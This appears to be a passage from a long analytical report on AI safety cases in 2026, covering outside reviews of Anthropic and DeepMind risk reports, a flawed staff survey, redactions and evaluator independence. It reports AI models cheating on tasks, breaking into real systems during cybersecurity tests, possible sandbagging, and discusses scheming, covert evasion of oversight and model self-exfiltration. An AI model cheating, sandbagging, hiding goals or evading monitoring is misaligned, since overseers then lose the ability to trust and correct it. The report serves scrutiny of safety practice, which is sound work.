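Many observers think the pauses were mainly about money and politics. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, analysts and former government evaluators suggested that the companies wanted public favour and a say in their own regulation, shortly before American elections and planned stock market listings. Anthropic announced the November delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day of the listing.

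However, commercial pressure can explain almost any decision, which makes it a weak explanation of a particular one. In August, it gave OpenAI a reason not to pause training. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. A training pause seems unlikely to have reassured them, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that new models would still come soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

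The article also reports a worry that outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a training run that went badly, so "we stopped for safety" could become a standard excuse. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post similarly asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was due to spend the next few weeks on later stages anyway. One replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. That possibility offers some protection against a lie, but not much against a real delay that happened to fall at a convenient time. However, Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, which is hard to explain as a lull in the schedule.

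OpenAI's August measures and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra responded to particular findings, and the remedies matched the faults. Public pressure may have made the company's standards stricter, but the test results determined which work and which model fell short of them. The November delay fits the pressure explanation better, because it had no specific trigger and came at a good time for Anthropic's reputation, though the need for better security around the weights could still be real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious.

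The record best supports the conclusion that test results, incidents and executives' judgement decided these cases, and that any full written argument came later or dealt with something else. This is not necessarily a fault. When a model has just broken into another company's systems, executives should stop the run before anyone writes a full safety case. A written case is more useful when they are deciding whether to restart, because someone then has to argue that the problem is fixed. OpenAI's experience in September suggests that this argument deserved more scrutiny than it got.

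## What have outside reviewers found in the published cases?

Outside reviewers have found more fault with the arguments in the published cases than with their conclusions. In four reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed that the risk was low, though in one it judged that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Six researchers who examined Google DeepMind's case on scheming concluded that the company's tests gave only weak support to its main claims. All of these reviews appeared after the developer had started using or selling the model.

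### DeepMind's argument about scheming

The six reviewers behind *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. Under this method, a safety case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Reviewers go through the argument step by step and list their doubts, called defeaters. They ask whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and they write "counter-cases", structured arguments for the opposite conclusion.

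DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The model only has to lack one of the abilities, and DeepMind tested for both, so the case could still hold despite a mistake in one set of tests. But a mistake in the first premise would invalidate the case, because a model that can do severe harm without much stealth is dangerous however badly it does on a stealth test.

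DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples. They also read the sources DeepMind cited on situational awareness and found support for the view that situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but not for the view that the "basic" level is the right minimum for severe harm.

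### Two accidents as counter-examples

The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without unusual stealth, and thought two were especially clear. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Both incidents resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls.

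Both were accidents, while DeepMind's case is about deliberate harm. CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to DeepMind's statement that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", but the argument depends only on a narrower claim, that people trying to cause severe harm get caught unless they are very good at hiding it. An engineer who makes an honest mistake has no motive to hide it and doesn't have to work out which bad change the checks will miss, because among a great many changes one happens to get through.

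The examples still weaken the narrower claim somewhat, because most software checks examine the change and not its author's intentions. A saboteur with the same access could have submitted the same CrowdStrike update, and it would presumably have passed. The update did its damage almost at once, so the saboteur would not have had to keep up a deception for months. A model that writes a large share of a company's code would also have many more chances than a single employee. The accidents therefore weaken the premise for quick, one-off sabotage, but they have little bearing on slower schemes, such as corrupting years of safety research, where most of the difficulty is staying hidden.

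DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold. Elsewhere DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", which would probably exclude CrowdStrike as well. DeepMind could fairly answer that neither example counts, but it would then have to define severe harm, which is what the reviewers wanted.

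### What the tests showed

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow version of the second premise, that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the broad version, that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached much the same verdicts on situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, and the reviewers thought that behavioural tests alone could not justify a high-stakes deployment.

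The scope of DeepMind's case was also unclear. It covers "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Gmail. DeepMind also did not explain which observations would make the case expire. This omission matters because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so the company has commercial reasons to develop them.

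The reviewers read DeepMind's safety framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card but couldn't link the case to the release. They still judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh for a research paper. They acknowledged that the gaps reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to DeepMind, and they praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses.

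The reviewers cite no published reply from DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the lead author of DeepMind's paper, clarified the top-level claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers don't report its view of their criticisms. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, for reasons such as its missing description of the system, and asked for more information before spending months on the rest.

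### METR and the sabotage reports

METR had much better access to Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted text, a draft of its internal stress-testing team's criticism, and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also interviewed key employees, asked Anthropic to confirm in writing a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

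METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's claim that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might not need to hide anything, because it could in theory do simple "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR considered it unlikely for a model of such limited ability.

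METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections. The model might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios as tests, and the company's alignment assessment had missed misbehaviour that METR had seen. For example, while measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

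The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence, beyond a small survey of its own staff, to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR was "uncertain" about one of the report's four key claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR accepted the conclusion despite these doubts partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and it wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. Anthropic's executives didn't have that evidence when they decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the report would have justified the release in early February.

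### A survey of 16 employees

METR examined the same staff survey more closely when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR covered only the section on automated research and development (R&D), in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy and no longer distinguished between its models, so the company relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in the tools around it.

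In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The worst problem with the employee survey was its answer options. The most sceptical was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a substantial risk. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

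The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a dangerous level. It labelled the table containing the crucial question as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR doubted that people answer such questions accurately, however they are worded, because its earlier trials had shown how poorly developers judge the effect of AI on their work.

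METR called the sample size a minor issue. If one in ten Anthropic researchers believed the model had met the threshold, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16).

At first, three of the 16 participants answered that the model would probably reach the threshold and two that it already could. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It didn't follow up in the same way with the other 11, some of whom might have misread the question in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

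One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a negative. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review. Two months earlier, METR had written in its Opus 4.6 review that all five had changed their answers. It learned otherwise only through further correspondence with Anthropic, which is a good reason to let reviewers ask follow-up questions.

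METR also found a gap in the argument that survey evidence could not fill. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. But progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction. METR thought this speed-up alone could lead to the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

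METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science. This inference from experience is better than the one people made about the Nimrod, because thousands of capable users were trying to get as much work as possible out of Opus 4.6. They would probably have noticed quickly if it could replace researchers. But this evidence, too, became available only after the release.

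### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic revised its texts in response to METR, sometimes extensively. METR's draft review of the pilot listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published review listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted material about how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4, and the company added a description of what it had withheld. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse every concern the reviewers raised, and had chosen to publish rather than wait for a consensus.

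After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report on 3 March, METR (2026) listed the issues it could drop, including two significant and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had considered only reinforcement learning as a source of misaligned goals, although earlier training could also produce them. The other was that two sections didn't make clear which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Both were gaps in the reasoning. The remaining issues included the weak evidence about the model's capabilities, which Anthropic could hardly have fixed in a week.

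The February report changed least. METR expected Anthropic to clarify that one survey respondent had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in tools. Expecting these edits, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue, but it advised readers to use its original review. The main problems with the survey remained because Anthropic couldn't fix them by editing the report.

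These were nearly all changes to documents. The model was already on sale, so the text was the easiest thing to change, and a more accurate text is worth having. METR had also recommended changes in practice, such as increasing the monitoring of staff sessions with Anthropic's coding agent from 10% to nearly 100%, and replacing the staff survey with tests that could establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. The August Risk Report does include one such test, in which models look for the root causes of old research problems, though Anthropic may have been planning it anyway.

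### Who chooses the reviewers

DeepMind did not choose its reviewers. Anyone can review a case that a company has published, but only from the public text. Reviewers need the company's permission to see private evidence, so the company chooses who reviews it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's criteria for evaluators, including expertise in testing advanced models and independence, which includes holding no shares in Anthropic. The company is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

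The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have had the August report reviewed even if the executives didn't want a review, but it didn't request one. thezvi thought the trust should at least do so next time. METR later did an outside review of two sections by arrangement with the company, so the public hasn't yet seen whether the trust would insist on a review against the company's wishes.

In a September newsletter post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) answered no, arguing that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that it works in a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

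The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The charge of dependence is harder to settle. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn work, apart from free use of the models, and by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It has also published findings that embarrassed the company. Still, an evaluator whose most important work depends on access has a reason to avoid losing it, even if nobody mentions the possibility.

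### What the reviewers may publish

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its reports. METR accepted this while the process was a pilot, but said it wanted to move to terms under which the company could only remove sensitive details. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve publication of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside the four companies, although METR had not designed the exercise to hold them robustly to account.

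| METR's publication | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 12 March | Veto and redaction | Details in one minor issue, which METR rephrased |
| Review of the February report's R&D section | 8 May | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Review of the August report's misalignment section | 20 October | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
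| Assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research | 5 November | Redaction only | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review came out five days after Anthropic announced better terms, but it was done under the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had started before the announcement, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and considered their review relatively lightweight.

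Anthropic never used its veto on the published reviews and made few changes to their text. It removed far more once it had given up the veto, probably more because of what METR had seen than because of any change of attitude. The early reviews dealt mostly with a document that Anthropic had written for publication, while the autumn assessment drew on data about how the company builds its models. A veto can also influence reviewers even if the company never uses it. If Anthropic had blocked a review entirely, outsiders could have found out only because METR was free to mention that a review was under way.

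METR used different criteria to review what Anthropic withheld from the public in its reports. It asked whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had fairly balanced its interests against the public's, and whether the missing passages mattered to any disagreement. It approved of the redactions in the pilot. The Opus 4.6 report had five, and METR thought publishing them would have somewhat harmed Anthropic's interests without telling the public much more about the risk, though it would have released part of one.

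### Six evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six evaluators, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

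METR began its work before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and some 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This is close to the danger METR had described in May, of research speeding up a great deal before AI can do all of it.

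METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a serious concern if fast progress is itself the danger. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers now have to trust METR about the private evidence instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the reasoning themselves.

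On the same day, METR used its access to check the August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than the earlier ones because thresholds determine which precautions apply.

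The private text of the August report was also less certain than the public one, which nobody working from the published report could have noticed. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote in the private version that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

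### Argument, evidence and decision

The DeepMind review showed that the public text is enough for a reviewer to test the argument. Six people with no inside access found an undefined top-level claim, an unsupported premise and tests that covered less than the conclusion needed. METR's point about partial automation was a similar criticism.

Reviewers need to see how a company produced its evidence to test it. The problems with the survey's wording and the missing answer became known because Anthropic shared the questions and discussed the follow-up. Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete harmful side tasks had methodological flaws, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

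Some outside reviewers test the safeguards themselves instead of reviewing a safety case. METR lists two such exercises on its website, each lasting three weeks, and both exposed new vulnerabilities. In March, a METR staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. METR also tested OpenAI's monitoring with a Redwood Research employee, and the results came out in October. In addition, METR tests some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A company can act on such findings before it launches a model, even if it never writes a safety case.

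No published review has yet assessed a company's decision to release a model. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports assess how large the risk is, so a company could agree with a review completely and still not know whether it should have released the model. METR's review of the February report didn't cover Anthropic's claim that the benefits of its development and deployment justified the risks, which is the part of the report closest to a decision. Reviewers could come closer to assessing the decision if they saw the draft that executives saw, the internal criticism, and the executives' response to it.

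They would also have to work faster or start sooner. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report about a month after starting, and its review of the February R&D section took about nine weeks. But METR sent Anthropic a draft of the Opus 4.6 review on 25 February, 14 days after receiving the report. Anthropic's new waiting period for frontier models is also 14 days, so a reviewer who received the case on the first day could have objections ready by the last day.

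## Does publishing a safety case lend a decision credit it has not earned?

Publishing a safety case probably gives a decision unearned credit among people who know the case exists but haven't read it. Careful readers are harder to reassure. One blogger who worked through Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report finished it less confident that the risk was low.

The worry can be set out as an argument:

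1. Readers take the existence of a safety case as evidence that the system is safe.
2. The developer chooses who writes the case, what counts as passing, what to redact and when to publish.
3. The developer would have made the same decision without the case.
4. So publishing the case raises trust in the system without making it safer.

A safety case can justifiably raise trust without making a system safer. Inspecting a sound bridge doesn't make it sounder, but people are right to trust it more afterwards. The trust is unearned only if the developer would have published much the same case for an unsafe system, so the argument that it is unearned relies heavily on the developer's control over the text. That argument also has a gap, because a safety case could make a system safer without changing the decision to release it, for example if an outside reader finds a fault that the company then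 fixes.

### Documents that work by existing

Sociologists have long studied organisations that gain from a procedure whether or not it works. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper. A university, for example, keeps certain departments even if few students enrol. These structures make an organisation look legitimate, which brings it support and discourages people from questioning its conduct. Since they can also get in the way of the work, organisations often "decouple" the two. They keep the formal structure, let staff do the job in their own way, and avoid checking closely whether the two match.

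On this theory, an AI company would publish safety cases because responsible companies are expected to, while its engineers tested models much as before. The engineers could still be careful, since Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. The events of 2026 fit this theory fairly well. Tests and incidents led companies to stop training runs and cancel a release, and the long written arguments mostly came later or addressed something else.

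Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a similar pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British institutions. Auditors often check an organisation's control systems rather than the work itself, and the public takes comfort from the audit without knowing what it covered. When an audit misses a scandal, the usual response is to demand more audits. Power thought auditing could also go wrong by "colonising" an organisation, so that staff reshape their work to make it easier to audit. thezvi has a related concern about Anthropic's alignment tests, because a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage the measurement.

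Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) comes closest to the problem of AI safety cases. Clarke studied plans for cleaning up an enormous oil spill, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and protecting Americans in a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents" because the planners had no experience that could show whether the plans would work. The planners compared each unfamiliar disaster with something familiar, for instance by treating a huge spill as a larger version of the small ones crews already knew how to clean up. The plans still reassured people that experts knew how to handle these disasters.

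Some AI safety arguments rely on such comparisons. Google DeepMind, for example, compares a scheming model with a dishonest employee. But a developer can run its model thousands of times and see what it does, whereas nobody can rehearse a nuclear war. Clarke's description therefore doesn't fit a claim that testers can check directly, such as that a filter blocks requests about pathogens. It fits much better with a claim about how a model would behave in a situation nobody has observed.

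Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, who study workplace safety, argue in *Writing Plans Instead of Eliminating Risks* (2022) that safety paperwork can reduce safety when people do it instead of dealing with the hazard. The Nimrod project team did this when it rated hazard H73 "Tolerable" and left the hot duct as it was. All four works explain how a document can get credit it doesn't deserve. How often AI safety cases do so is a separate question that depends on who reads them and how.

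### How readers have responded

The best evidence of unearned credit concerns a policy, not a safety case. Until February 2026, many people believed that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't keep the risk from its models acceptably low. GovAI points out that a footnote allowed the company to weaken its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct people who thought so. People who knew about the policy but not the footnote therefore gave Anthropic credit for a stronger commitment than it had made.

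The August Risk Report had a different effect on thezvi, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports and now wrote that he had been wrong. He thought better of Anthropic for disclosing so much, assuming it wasn't leaving out the worst. But he also assumed that Anthropic had made the best arguments it could find, and they were weaker than he had expected, so he became less confident that the risk was low. Anthropic rated the risk "low", and he was inclined to call it "medium". He trusted the company's honesty more and its models less, a combination that the argument at the start of this section doesn't allow for.

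Journalists weren't reassured either. Axios led with the rising risk, and The Next Web led with a gap in Anthropic's protections against biological weapons. But studying such documents is their job, and the August report is 186 pages long. A customer choosing between two AI products, or a legislator with ten minutes to prepare, is more likely to know only that Anthropic publishes risk reports and to count that in its favour.

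Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could give one group of people a model's test results, give another group the same results with a full safety case, and tell a third only that the developer had published a case. Each group would estimate how safe the model is. If the third group's confidence rose as much as the second's, that would suggest people were persuaded by the publication of a safety case rather than by its content. Repeating the experiment with a serious flaw planted in the case would show whether readers noticed it.

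### What the developer controls

The premise about the developer's control is mostly true of Anthropic, although the company has accepted some limits. Its control is clearest over the criteria. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in August that its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but do not meet the new threshold.

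The new wording may be better, because a threshold about replacing rare experts is more specific than one about "help", which a good search engine could also provide. Anthropic also announced the change and described it near the beginning of the report. But a reader who knows only that the models are below the threshold can't tell that it changed. thezvi now expects AI companies to find a way round a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to take precautions with a model that is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks they have made good release decisions so far, but he would still like them to honour a threshold when they think it shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions.

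The ratings leave even more to the company's judgement. thezvi notes that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. An outsider can object to the reasoning behind a rating but can't show that the rating is wrong.

Anthropic's control over redactions is less complete. The company wrote in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4, that technical employees, its internal stress-testing team and METR could all see the text it had redacted, and that it had asked the stress-testing team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. This makes it harder to redact something embarrassing and give security as the reason.

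For the August report, Anthropic also asked one of its own models to check the section on misalignment. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and began with a statement of the conflict of interest. It described the section as candid and largely faithful but included three criticisms, which Anthropic published:

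- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. Still, few companies publish the objection that their own document is too reassuring, and readers who reach that objection can give the document less weight.

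### Do safety cases improve safety at all?

The argument also assumes that the developer would have made the same decision without the safety case. The older industries ought to have evidence on whether safety cases change decisions, but researchers there have hardly studied the question.

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research and concluded that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main study of their effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three reviewers work at the University of York, where much of the modern method began, so they had little to gain from this conclusion.

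Good evidence about whether safety cases work is hard to get. No company will pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. Projects differ too much for simple comparison, many companies can't share their data, and few safety cases are public. Researchers need examples to study how safety cases work or fail, which gives AI developers a reason to publish theirs apart from their reputation.

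Habli and colleagues think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect. They cost money that could pay for other safety work, and writing them influences what engineers regard as good practice. It is therefore useful to compare safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed technical standards that tell engineers what to do. The researchers also want studies of how safety cases produce their effects. For example, writing the argument by hand may help engineers understand the system better. If so, a company that had a language model draft the case would get the document without most of the benefit.

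Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest, which is confirmation bias. Her remedy is to have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Habli and colleagues accept this criticism as credible, but they reject as false another common one, that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. That second criticism is less obviously false for AI, as the timing of Anthropic's pilot report showed.

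Confirmation bias makes the worry about unearned credit more serious, because a safety case can gain that credit without anyone being dishonest. A sincere team can write an overconfident case, its managers can believe it, and the public can reasonably trust them because they are plainly sincere.

The older industries also have a safeguard that AI lacks. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) draws on reviews of safety cases in six British industries, where the cases are usually confidential and regulators can withhold or withdraw permission to operate. The public trusts a nuclear power station because a regulator has licensed it, and most people will never see its safety case. An AI developer that publishes a case without needing anyone's approval is asking readers to do the regulator's job, mostly without the regulator's access or powers.

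Sujan and colleagues therefore advised hospitals, whose safety management is less mature, to use safety cases to set out their risks, not to demonstrate acceptable safety to regulators. They based this on quick literature reviews by industry experts and a workshop, so it is informed advice and not a measured result. The advice seems right for AI companies too, and it is roughly what Anthropic did when it called its documents risk reports.

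There is good evidence that Anthropic would have made the same release decision without its pilot report, which came too late for the release. Anthropic described later edits to the report as clarifying the situation "rather than introducing new safeguards". For decisions made since then, it is unproven that AI developers would have decided the same way without their safety cases.

### What outsiders can find

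The usual reply to the worry is that publication lets outsiders find errors. The August report is a good test, because Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs it. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and splits the risk from them by kind of misalignment. For each kind, the risk is

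likelihood × harm if it happens × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it happens | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in certain situations | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with likelihood | Low |

The middle row is the most worrying. A model that had hidden bad goals in most situations could do enormous harm, and Anthropic is only moderately confident that it would prevent that harm. The total stays small only if such misalignment is very unlikely. The evidence that it is unlikely is largely that nobody has seen it, which is informative only if the models couldn't hide it. Much of the argument therefore depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities",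 meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight.

The post calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy", although it finds the case against pervasive misalignment reasonable as a whole. thezvi particularly doubted that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of the company. Both writers found the weak points from the text alone, without inside information. Anthropic had already listed the main one, the possibility of stronger covert capabilities, among the report's limitations, and conceded that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about those capabilities did.

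Giving outsiders access to evidence exposes different errors than publishing a safety case does. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its models could have reached the internet, and reported three break-ins to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged and found no other cases as severe.

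The fourth break-in, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic published a sabotage report on that model without knowing about the incident. Outsiders could not have found the incident by reading the report, and staff later found it because someone else was about to look at the data.

### A rating that went up

Another reply is that a company publishing only to win trust wouldn't publish things that damage it. In August, three months from its stock market listing, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to the review by Mythos 5, the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If that account is right, the rating could have stayed at "very low", so the report was not simply a formality.

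Raising the rating from "very low" to "low" hurt Anthropic less than it might seem. "Low" is still reassuring, and the company had already disclosed the break-ins it gave as the reason. Keeping the rating at "very low" two weeks after that disclosure would have invited ridicule. Anthropic had also prepared readers in April, when it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

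Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, The Next Web reports. Events had made the company less sure of its own reasoning. Raising the rating was sensible, since a tidy argument can be wrong in ways its writers haven't thought of, but it also means that the executives' judgement set the rating, not the written case. thezvi also found that one of the case's eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total could hardly have been "very low" in the first place.

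Anthropic's disclosure about biological weapons went much further against its interests. The Next Web describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off logging, so nobody could later review flagged conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

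Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read all 62, found no clearly concerning misuse, and judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. But the company also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

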